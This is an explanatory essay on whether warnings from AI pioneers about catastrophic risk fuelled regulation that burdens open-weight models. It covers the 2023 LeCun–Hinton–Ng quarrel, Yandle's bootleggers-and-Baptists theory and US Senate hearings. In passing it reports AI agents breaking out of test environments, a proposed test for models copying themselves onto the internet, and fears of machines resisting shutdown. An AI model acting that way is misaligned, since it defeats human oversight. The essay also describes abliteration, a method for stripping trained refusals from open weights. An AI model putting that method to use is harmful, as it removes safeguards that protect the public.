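# Do AI Pioneers' Warnings Feed Restrictive Regulation? The Dispute with Open-Source Advocates

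## The people, open-weight AI and the charge against the warnings

Since 2023, several scientists who laid the foundations of modern artificial intelligence have warned that it could cause a catastrophe and asked governments to regulate it. Advocates of open-source AI argue that warnings from respected scientists lend authority to new rules, which fall hardest on developers who let anyone download their models. Some of these developers then give up, they say, leaving AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Because this charge is about the warnings' effects, a critic can make it without showing that the scientists are lying or even wrong about the danger.

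### The six researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies nearly all current AI. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the years when the three worked together to revive interest in neural networks. The three have since come to disagree about policy.

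Hinton, who also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, takes the hardest line on open release. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, by Balakrishnan and McIntyre, reports that he has called for a ban on open-source models and likened releasing big ones to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain.

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of AI's capabilities and risks. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes him as saying that several concerns were "only theoretical until this year". In May 2023, according to Fortune, he wanted governments to register and audit companies that build powerful models, and to require some form of certification for people who work closely with those systems. In October 2026, he and Hinton joined some 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator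 and the disclosure of AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

LeCun is a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs. He was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, for years the leading American publisher of downloadable models. He accepts rules for products that reach the public but told an online audience in 2023 that he saw no point in regulating research and development. His posts that October started a public quarrel with the other two laureates. He had not softened three years later, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments at leading companies. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were entirely preventable and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" containment.

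Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and argues that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which deep learning first proved effective. She rejects a simple choice between open and closed AI and would let several degrees of openness coexist, at least according to *AI Researchers Advocate for Openness Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), an unsigned, AI-written summary of a panel she shared with Hinton and Andrew Ng.

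Ng, who once led the research group Google Brain and co-founded the online-teaching company Coursera, is the most direct of the critics. In a 2026 letter in his newsletter, The Batch, he complained of years of lobbying "for regulatory capture or to suppress open source", and wrote that lobbyists had used science-fiction fears, including human extinction, to push for burdensome requirements. He drew a comparison with the many American states that require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money, a rule he considers worse than none. But he also accepted that AI now poses a legitimate cybersecurity risk and approved of moderate steps against it. Because he accused lobbyists and did not name Hinton or Bengio, a critic who wants to use his complaint against them has to add that their warnings supply the fears that lobbyists use.

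### What changes when a developer releases the weights

A language model predicts what text should follow the user's text. It converts the user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds these with a vast store of other numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the predictions improve, and is by far the most expensive step. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Anyone with a file of the weights and enough hardware can run or alter the model without paying to train it again.

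A company with a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Users send their requests to the company's computers, where it can log, filter or refuse them, or close a user's account. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the company can withdraw the model the same day. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses these controls, because requests stay on the user's own machine and nobody can recall the copies. A user can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, either with a little further training or by finding the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and editing it out of the weights, a technique hobbyists call abliteration. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of versions of advanced models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and notes that making one takes little skill or money.

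The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. A hospital or a law firm can use an open-weight model without sending its records to another company. Researchers outside the big laboratories can look inside the model and test it in ways its maker did not plan. Small firms can build on it, which limits what owners of closed models can charge.

"Open-source" means more than this, though people on all sides of the dispute use the word loosely. Strictly, open-source AI comes with what an outsider needs to study, change and share it. Stanford HAI's standard requires developers to publish the code, the tools, and the training data or at least an auditable account of the data. Most of the models at issue are only open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them but outsiders cannot see what went into them. James Landay, the institute's director, calls this "open distribution".

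Those who urge caution point out that a release is permanent, whereas a developer who mistakenly keeps a model closed loses some months of useful work and can then reverse the decision. Dangerous abilities also don't stay with the leading companies for long, since open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake because it sells closed models, says its main worry is biology, because a capable model might soon help an attacker turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years even when all goes well. Hinton also fears that AI systems will slip out of human control altogether. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2026, he called the recent escapes from test environments "scary", as Buntz (2026) reported in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li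 and Ng converge and diverge*.

Open-source advocates reply that closed models carry their own dangers. Landay argues that if a handful of firms control the best systems, those firms decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values are built in. Users who have stored years of work with one provider find it hard to leave. Closed models are not reliably safe either. In a July 2026 letter quoted by Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, a group of technology companies points out that they too "can be breached, misused, or fail" without outsiders noticing. On cybersecurity, Ng argues that software that finds flaws in code will favour defenders in the long run, because they can repair whatever it finds. He grants that there is a risky period first, in which attackers may find flaws before anyone has fixed them.

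The dispute therefore depends largely on whether wide access to a given ability helps attackers or defenders more. The answer may well differ between computer code and biological viruses, because only code can be repaired within hours. The dispute also depends on whether one worries more about many people misusing AI or a few people controlling it, which no safety test will settle. Several of the parties have moved away from a simple yes or no to open weights. Anthropic writes that it does not seek a ban on open-weight models as a category. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes widening access in stages and assessing at each one how much danger a release would add to what existing open-weight models already pose. This is a version of what the policy debate calls marginal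 risk.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves, for instance by keeping rivals out. An owner of closed models has an obvious motive to attempt this, since a good free model undercuts its prices. But capture alone doesn't account for a scientist who wants the rule for its own sake, and the dispute over the pioneers is about that role. In 1983, the American economist Bruce Yandle proposed an account of regulation that includes such sincere supporters.

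Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and expected industry to welcome his efforts to strike out the costly ones, but some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he explained this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, and they lobby for them openly. The bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close on Sundays. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other to support the same laws.

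Sixteen years later, Yandle stated the theory more exactly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. He argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter want it. The moral campaigners justify it to the public, the profiteers put money into the politics, and neither group could succeed alone. He added that the profiteers care far more about a rule's details than about its principle. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking, which would please many Baptists, would ruin their trade. His best real example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive smoke-cleaning equipment at every new coal-fired power station, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal, because the rule removed their cleaner competitors' advantage.

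The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in June 2023. A week earlier, Hinton and Bengio, scientists campaigning on AI risk, had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had a product to protect, had also signed. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) cast the believers in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss) as Baptists who "really mean it". His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competition. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison the next month on a podcast sponsored by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

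Andreessen makes a stronger claim than Yandle. He holds that the bootleggers win, with the Baptists, even when they are sincere and right, serving as cover for a rule that suits the companies. Yandle claimed only that lasting regulation needs both groups. He drew on earlier economists who had found that no single interest gets its way entirely, and he ended his first essay by remarking that the saloon was still there, usually on Sundays too. By Yandle's reasoning, the joint statement of 2023 is also weak evidence of an alliance, because it proposed no rule, and the bootleggers' influence shows in the details of rules.

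Still, one can see why the model appeals to critics who respect Hinton. They need not call him corrupt. His sincerity is what makes him useful to others, because a campaigner with something to sell would persuade fewer people, and so his decision to leave Google and speak freely makes matters worse on this view. Defending his character does nothing to answer the charge. (Andreessen himself did not stay so polite. Later in the essay he suggests that AI's builders confess guilt in order to claim credit for the importance of their work.)

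The bootleggers-and-Baptists model, however, fits Hinton less well than it fits Bengio. Someone who asks for audits and gets a law that drives out open models has arguably served as cover for somebody else's aim. Hinton has asked outright for open models to be restricted, so if he gets his way he has not been fooled, and critics have to argue with him about whether the restriction is wise. The Sunday example also works whether or not alcohol does harm. A rule can enrich bootleggers and save lives at once, so showing that a safety law favours large companies does not by itself show that the country would be better off without it.

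Some critics of regulation also stand to profit from the policies they support. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) repeated the charge for Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in the start-ups it wants to spare from regulation. When Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others defended open models in July 2026, Forlini (2026) asked in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* whether they meant it. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models.

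### Four questions for each case

Stated in general terms, the charge is too loose to confirm or refute. It becomes more manageable when one takes a single law, order or proposal and asks:

1. Did a pioneer issue a warning?
2. Did officials cite it, or give its author a role?
3. Did the resulting text burden open release?
4. Did it take effect?

The question about the text needs the most care, and Yandle's advice to read the details applies. A duty to publish a safety plan costs an open developer about as much as a closed one. But a developer who has published a model's weights cannot comply with a duty to monitor users or shut down every copy. Liability for what strangers do with an altered version creates the same kind of problem. Licensing, which requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model, may or may not put open developers at a disadvantage, depending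 on the conditions. Much also depends on whom a law exempts. A bill that a governor vetoes never takes effect, although the prospect of it may have frightened some developers in the meantime.

Answering yes to all four questions would still not prove that the warning caused the rule. Officials may quote a famous scientist in support of something they had already decided to do for reasons of national security or because a company asked them to. Conversely, a warning that no official ever cites may still have contributed to a rule by changing what voters and legislators worry about. Settling the matter would require knowing what officials would have done if the pioneer had kept quiet, and that is rarely on record. Ng's 2026 letter illustrates the problem. Ng traces the push for a White House order on frontier models, those among the most capable at the time, to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually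 good at finding weaknesses in software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reported that April that Bengio had also warned about Mythos and called for urgent international cooperation. But the model's capabilities would probably have alarmed the White House without his warning.

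## The October 2023 quarrel among the pioneers

In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused his fellow laureates of helping to destroy open-source AI. He was responding to two public warnings from that spring, neither of which mentions open-source AI.

### The warnings of March and May 2023

In March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) also proposes longer-term policies, including new regulators for AI, official tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits, certification and liability for harm. Bengio and Russell signed. The institute's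 staff had consulted both men while drafting the text, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio did not expect the pause itself to achieve much. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded, quotes him telling reporters that "six months is not going to be enough".

Hinton did not sign. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported, and told an interviewer that if the research did not happen in America, it would happen in China. He thought the risk was existential and fairly close, but he wanted development to continue, with comparable resources devoted to safety. The two pioneers best known for their warnings therefore disagreed about the first concrete measure proposed to them.

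The pause would also have been an odd means of regulatory capture, because the only companies that could train anything beyond GPT-4 were a handful of leading closed ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the letter, though the news site DailyAI later mistakenly counted Altman and Hassabis among its supporters. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had become famous for an image generator that anyone could download, did sign. The letter's longer-term policies include certification, which could well burden open developers, but that would depend on details the letter does not give.

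No laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) nevertheless credited it with making deep fears about AI respectable. The article pointed to worried voters, safety commitments the White House had obtained from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China hurrying to finish their rules. Some of those rules were well under way before the letter appeared, so the letter can at most have sped them up.

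The second warning was the one-sentence statement of 30 May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised it, and more than 350 people had signed by the time The New York Times' *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* appeared. Hinton signed this time, with Bengio and Russell, and so did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that no leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

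The statement was easy to sign because it was a single sentence and proposed no policy. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it although he did not believe that AI threatened humanity with extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had understood the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean a danger "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and that the headlines surprised him. Ng's first response was polite. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers a week later, he wrote that he really respected some of the scientists who had signed, but that he did not get it. By October he was much less polite, though by then he was criticizing the companies.

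### LeCun's posts

The British government had called an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November. LeCun was already complaining in the Financial Times of "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", a phrase that Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* repeated with some scorn. On 29 October Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for recognising the arguments about existential risk. He credited these arguments to Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and told LeCun that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute them.

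LeCun replied at length in a post that *Regulate Us!*, an online forum thread, preserves in full. He answered the remark about lobbying by saying that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying on a massive scale and attempting to capture the industry's regulation. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research and development. If the three men's campaigns succeeded, he argued, regulation would end open-source AI. A few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control the systems through which people learn about the world, and with them everyone's "entire digital diet". He asked what that would mean for democracy and cultural diversity, and wrote that this kept him up at night.

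He expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge and culture. He thought they could reflect all of it only if people everywhere contributed to them, as they do to Wikipedia, and that people would not contribute to systems they could not access.

The post does not explain why safety rules would put an end to open models rather than just inconvenience them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gives a reason in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that a full model is a general-purpose device like a computer, and nobody can guarantee that a computer will never be used to send a blackmail threat. A developer who must guarantee that a model is harmless therefore cannot release it, and can only sell access to a narrow, supervised service while keeping the far more powerful original. On this account, a strict enough safety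 duty concentrates power, whatever the legislator intended. A weaker duty, such as testing a model and publishing the results, would not have this effect, so Howard's reasoning supports LeCun's prediction only for rules that demand a guarantee.

News reports differ about whom LeCun accused. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Altman, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The forum's copy of the post, DailyAI's copy and the CNBC report carried as NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* all name Amodei instead of Sutskever, so The Decoder seems to have got the name wrong. It also reports LeCun as saying that Hinton, Bengio and Russell supply the ammunition, but that sentence of the post doesn't mention Russell. LeCun names him a little later, as one of four vocal exceptions to what he takes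 to be academic opinion.

The press made a more consequential slip with the phrase "fear-mongering". LeCun wrote to Tegmark of "your fear-mongering campaigns" directly after naming him, Hinton and Bengio. CNBC applied the phrase to the chief executives instead, as did a later Business Insider article. Both outlets thus merged two groups that LeCun had kept apart, the scientists who spread the fear (Yandle's "Baptists") and the companies that profit from it (his "bootleggers").

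### Motive, effect and the size of the danger

LeCun's post contains claims of three different kinds, and they do not stand or fall together.

As to motive, he accused the company heads of seeking capture and did not accuse the scientists of anything of the sort. Two days later he told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research, code and models. He soon softened the charge against the executives as well. VentureBeat quotes him as thinking that some of them are "genuinely worried about existential risk", although they exaggerate it and suffer from a superiority complex, which leads them to believe that they may build such systems and the populace may not. In another post, which survives in an archive on Hugging Face, he wrote that Hassabis at least was sincere. This leaves rather little of the accusation of bad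 faith. (His manner was less charitable than his considered view. He congratulated Meta on being the one big company "not lying about AI existential risk", then objected that lying was a big word he had not used. He also confessed to giggling at a stranger's post that diagnosed Hinton as an "ultra-leftist" and Bengio as a "hopelessly naive idealist".)

The claim about effect matters most for open release. The argument is that the warnings strengthen a lobby, the lobby gets its rules, the rules end open AI, and concentration follows. LeCun wrote that the outcome would come about "inevitably", but each step could fail. Legislators might ignore the lobby, or listen to it and still exempt open models.

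LeCun thought product rules necessary in life-critical cases such as driving assistance. He objected above all to regulating research through a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties begin. He recalled an old export control on computers that could do more than a billion operations a second. Sony's PlayStation 2 games console exceeded that limit when it came out in 2000. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but a weaker one to a threshold that a regulator can revise. He also argued that regulating research presumes that researchers are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. That surely goes too far, since a state can require a drug company to get approval before a clinical trial without implying that its chemists are evil.

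He said little about the size of the danger. He called the doomsday scenarios preposterous and repeated only one of his reasons, that powerful AI systems will pursue objectives set by people, including guardrails. He added that existing language models do not work this way and that nobody should extrapolate from their weaknesses. His reassurance therefore concerned machines that nobody had yet built. Someone could accept all of it and still worry about what companies would do with the language models they were scaling up.

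The argument depends on this last claim more than its brevity suggests. Giving ammunition to people who want restrictions is regrettable only if the restrictions are a mistake. If extinction is a fantasy, giving up openness to prevent it achieves nothing. But if the danger is real and open release increases it, some concentration of power may be justified, even if LeCun is right about how it would come about.

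### Ng's accusation and the replies

Andrew Ng made a stronger claim about motive than LeCun did. In an interview with the Australian Financial Review, published on 30 October, he maintained that certain large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon. He was particularly concerned about a licensing requirement, which he thought "would crush innovation", according to 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder*. The accusation varied even within Business Insider's report the next day. Its summary says the companies were lying, while its headline, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), allows that they believed much of what they said.

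Ng's letter of 31 October is milder. His greatest fear there is that "overhyped risks" will help lobbyists obtain rules that suppress open source, which could happen without anyone lying. Like LeCun, he wanted to regulate how AI is used. He told the US Senate in a written statement that medical devices should be safe and underwriting software fair, but that regulating the technology itself was "ill-advised". He wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that he took the same message to business and government leaders in San Francisco two weeks after the summit.

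Hinton took the accusation personally. He posted that Ng was calling the extinction risk a big-tech conspiracy, and countered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His departure is strong evidence that he was sincere, and it refutes the idea that the fear came only from companies. It does not address the weaker claim in Ng's letter.

The most quoted exchange began when LeCun jokingly asked whether Skynet, the military computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* reports that Hinton responded by proposing to open-source nuclear weapons "to make them safer", since the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. LeCun replied that AI exists to make humanity smarter, not to wipe out cities, and that he didn't see the relevance.

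Hinton and LeCun were to some extent talking past each other. Hinton was mocking the idea that wide access is safe because well-meaning users will outnumber or overpower the others. LeCun did rely on that idea, having written that if AI can help the bad guys, it can also help the good guys to protect themselves. Whether this is true doesn't depend on what a technology is designed for, since plenty of things designed for good purposes make effective weapons. But Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't settle the question either. Hardly anyone uses a nuclear weapon to repair the damage from another one, so the comparison assumes that attack has the advantage, which is what the two men needed to argue about. Hinton's sarcasm does make plain that he was not unwittingly helping those who wanted to restrict open release. He opposed open release himself, and later said so explicitly.

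Bengio replied on the summit's second day, in an interview published as Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He argued that there was "too much uncertainty" and that the stakes were too high, without relying on any particular scenario. He pointed out that LeCun agreed human-level AI might be a few years to a few decades away. Bengio said that nobody, including LeCun, knew what would happen then, and that it was dangerous to assure the public without strong evidence that nothing would go wrong.

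This puts the burden of proof on the person who gives the reassurance, which seems right when the possible loss is everyone's life. It is much less useful for deciding what to do, because the catastrophe LeCun feared is also uncertain and very large, and someone could equally demand strong evidence that safety rules will not leave a few companies in charge of AI. Bengio half conceded this. He called the concentration of power his "number two problem", after existential risk, and advised governments to listen to independent voices, not only technology companies, when they wrote their rules. By early November both men were worried about a few companies controlling AI, and each thought the other's public statements dangerous, but only Bengio thought extinction was a real danger to weigh against that risk.

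Hassabis was the first of the executives LeCun had named to answer. He told CNBC on 31 October that DeepMind was not trying to achieve regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He divided the risks into present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling a general AI. He described misuse as a question about the proliferation of AI systems "and access to these systems", which pointed towards limits on open release even though he denied the motive. In 2025, LeCun made the same accusation against Amodei's company, Anthropic, The Decoder reported.

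### The Mozilla statement

Just before the summit, supporters of openness published their own open letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It accompanied a series of meetings on AI that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had begun with Columbia University that October. The letter eventually collected 1,821 signatures, including LeCun's and Ng's.

The signatories grant that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but answer that proprietary systems have the same weaknesses. They say experience has shown "time and time again" that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They add that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition. They therefore want support for independent research, for tools that help regulators monitor large systems, and for new companies trying to enter the market.

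The appeal to experience draws on ordinary software, where it is strong because a stranger who reads open code can find a flaw and everybody can install the repair. It applies only partly to AI. Outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, but they can't find a flaw by reading its weights as they could by reading code. If they find that the model helps people make weapons, no repair will reach the copies already downloaded.

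The statement contains little specific policy, which is how so many people could agree on it. It rejects the idea that tight proprietary control is "the only path" to safety, a view few participants in the debate held in that form. It does not mention licensing, compute thresholds or liability for altered models. The signatories say they have different views on how open-source AI "should be managed and released". They share a belief in open, responsible and transparent approaches, ranging from open source to open science. Both someone who wants every model published online and someone who would keep dangerous weights private but publish the safety tests could sign it.

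The list of signatories supports this. Arthur Mensch and Cédric O of Mistral, a French start-up that released its models' weights, had an obvious interest in light rules, as did Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League also signed, and both are known for demanding that governments do more about AI companies. Two researchers at Mila, Bengio's institute, signed too. Schneier signed five months after signing the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, also signed both. Their positions are consistent, because one can think that AI might cause a catastrophe and that openness helps to prevent it.

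That overlap makes both lists poor evidence of the profession's views. LeCun had claimed that the vast majority of academics supported open research and that very few believed in the doomsday scenarios. The Mozilla signatures give some support to the first claim but none to the second, and he cited no survey for either. The overlap also means that people who wanted open models restricted could not assume the extinction statement's signatories agreed with them.

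### What could be checked at the time

The companies were clearly trying to influence governments in 2023. DeepMind was advising the British government ahead of the summit, and Altman had appeared before the US Senate in May. It is harder to establish what they wanted from governments. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman told the senators he did not want to slow down open-source efforts, though they would still have to "comply with things". That same month, he and two colleagues proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

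As written, the proposal would not ban open AI. In October 2023 it would probably have spared every open model, since Meta's Llama 2 was, in The Decoder's estimate, about as good as the model OpenAI had already superseded. But open models improve, so an exemption that covers all of them one year may exclude the best of them a few years later unless someone keeps raising the threshold. Altman expressed the same idea in a later interview, reported in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, saying that safety rules for the most powerful systems "should only affect the people at the frontier", meaning OpenAI and a few others. This should reassure a small start-up more than an open developer that aims to reach the frontier.

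The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also distrusted the passage, but she saw the exemption as a way to escape regulation, not as an attempt at over-regulation. She thought Altman was asking governments to help his company keep its hold on the market. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Bryson (2023) argues that the exemption amounts to saying that AI and software are not a product. Critics could evidently read almost any proposal from OpenAI as self-serving, so such readings are weak evidence.

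Better evidence of motive came from inside the companies. Earlier in the year, Sutskever was asked why OpenAI no longer published its methods. He said that open-sourcing very potent AI was a bad idea, but that the safety side was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". In a leaked memo, a Google employee complained that open-source developers were doing with $100 what the company struggled to do with $10 million. These remarks show that people in both companies saw open models as rivals or secrecy as an advantage, but not that either company invented a danger or asked a government to ban anything.

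The rest of LeCun's case was a prediction, and three years later the few companies he feared do not control AI in the way he described. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone could download. This does not refute LeCun, because he predicted what would happen if the campaigns succeeded, and they had not ended open release. It is evidence against the stronger claim that famous scientists can end open AI just by frightening people enough. The mechanism he described remains plausible. When the largest companies were again asking for regulation in July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that they already had the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

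Others in the dispute predicted no better. Sutskever had fully expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but not everyone does. LeCun said that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable", but the best closed models have stayed ahead, though only by months.

Nobody could produce a decisive test of the danger itself. LeCun welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, the one result of the summit that promised some data, and hoped its studies would replace "wild speculations". When the quarrel broke out again in late November, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, wrote in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that LeCun had no plausible argument on regulation and risk, "just a hope". That is unfair to LeCun's argument about concentration, but roughly right about his argument that future systems will be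 safe.

### Whether a lobbyist's use of a warning counts against it

A warning does not become false because a lobbyist can use it. If a geologist warns that a dam may burst, the dam is no safer because the owner of a rival power station repeats the warning to the government. LeCun did not commit this fallacy outright, since he gave separate, though sketchy, reasons for thinking the danger was not real. But many people who have borrowed his word "ammunition" use it as though it rebutted the warnings.

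If being useful to an interested party discredited a statement, it would discredit LeCun's as much as Hinton's. Meta released its models openly, so it had good reason to want lawmakers to hear a Turing laureate say that extinction was preposterous and that research needed no rules. Either man may still have been right.

The ammunition charge makes better sense as a complaint about how the scientists spoke. People who know that others will use their authority bear some responsibility for what they leave unsaid. The extinction statement specified no policy, at a time when Altman had a proposal ready and most of the scientists had none so definite. The signatories could have added a second sentence saying they were not asking for restrictions on open research. Some, quite possibly including Hinton, would have refused to sign it, but the public would have learned which of them disagreed with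 LeCun about open models.

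## United States federal proposals, 2023 to 2025

Hinton argued against releasing large models openly after a lecture in Cambridge in May 2023. Bengio did the same in July, under oath, before a Senate subcommittee that was trying to write an AI law. In October, LeCun told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to ban open models. The subcommittee's hearings probably show most clearly how American legislators responded to the warnings.

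### What Altman asked for

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law first took up AI rules on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and did not include any of the six researchers introduced earlier.

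Altman proposed licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I* (2024). When one senator demanded specifics, he listed a new agency to grant and revoke licences, safety tests that models would have to pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of licences and compared AI with nuclear power plants, which require a licence to build.

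Who would need a licence? Altman said that a compute threshold would be the easiest line to draw, but that he would prefer to define dangerous capabilities. Pressed for examples, he offered two: the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create new biological agents. Below the line, lighter rules would apply. The two examples would have had very different effects on open release. Few models of 2023 could have helped anyone to design a pathogen, but a fairly modest one could write a persuasive message, so a loosely worded persuasion test might have caught many of the open models that Altman said he wanted to spare. (He was improvising, and had asked to send a more thoughtful answer later.)

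The senators and their witnesses discussed regulatory capture without prompting from LeCun. Marcus, who supported a new agency, warned that heavy burdens might "keep out the little players". Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them, and wondered whether it would be better to let people sue instead. Altman saw some danger in having only a few companies at the leading edge, but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer to monitor. The large companies also disagreed with each other. Montgomery told Graham that she saw no need for a new agency and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, a position close to LeCun's and Ng's.

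Human extinction hardly came up. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

### What Bengio and Russell said in July

By the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal was speaking of pandemic viruses, machines that resist being turned off and "an existential threat". He told the witnesses, Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that their written testimony had reinforced such nightmares, but added that he did not mean this as a criticism. A second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records their testimony.

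Bengio wanted licences for people and organisations, standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. Among the factors that governments could control, he put access first, meaning limits on who may use powerful systems. He also told the senators that, by his calculations, the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely to appear. He did not explain the calculations, and it's hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a figure in 2023.

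Bengio made his most direct remark about open release in answer to a question about elections. He pointed out that anyone could take a model that a company had made public and cheaply tune it to behave like an online troll, without paying the roughly $100 million that the original training cost. He said he didn't know how to fix this. When Blumenthal asked for suggestions, Bengio answered that one immediate fix was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He said governments could act here because very few companies were able to train such models.

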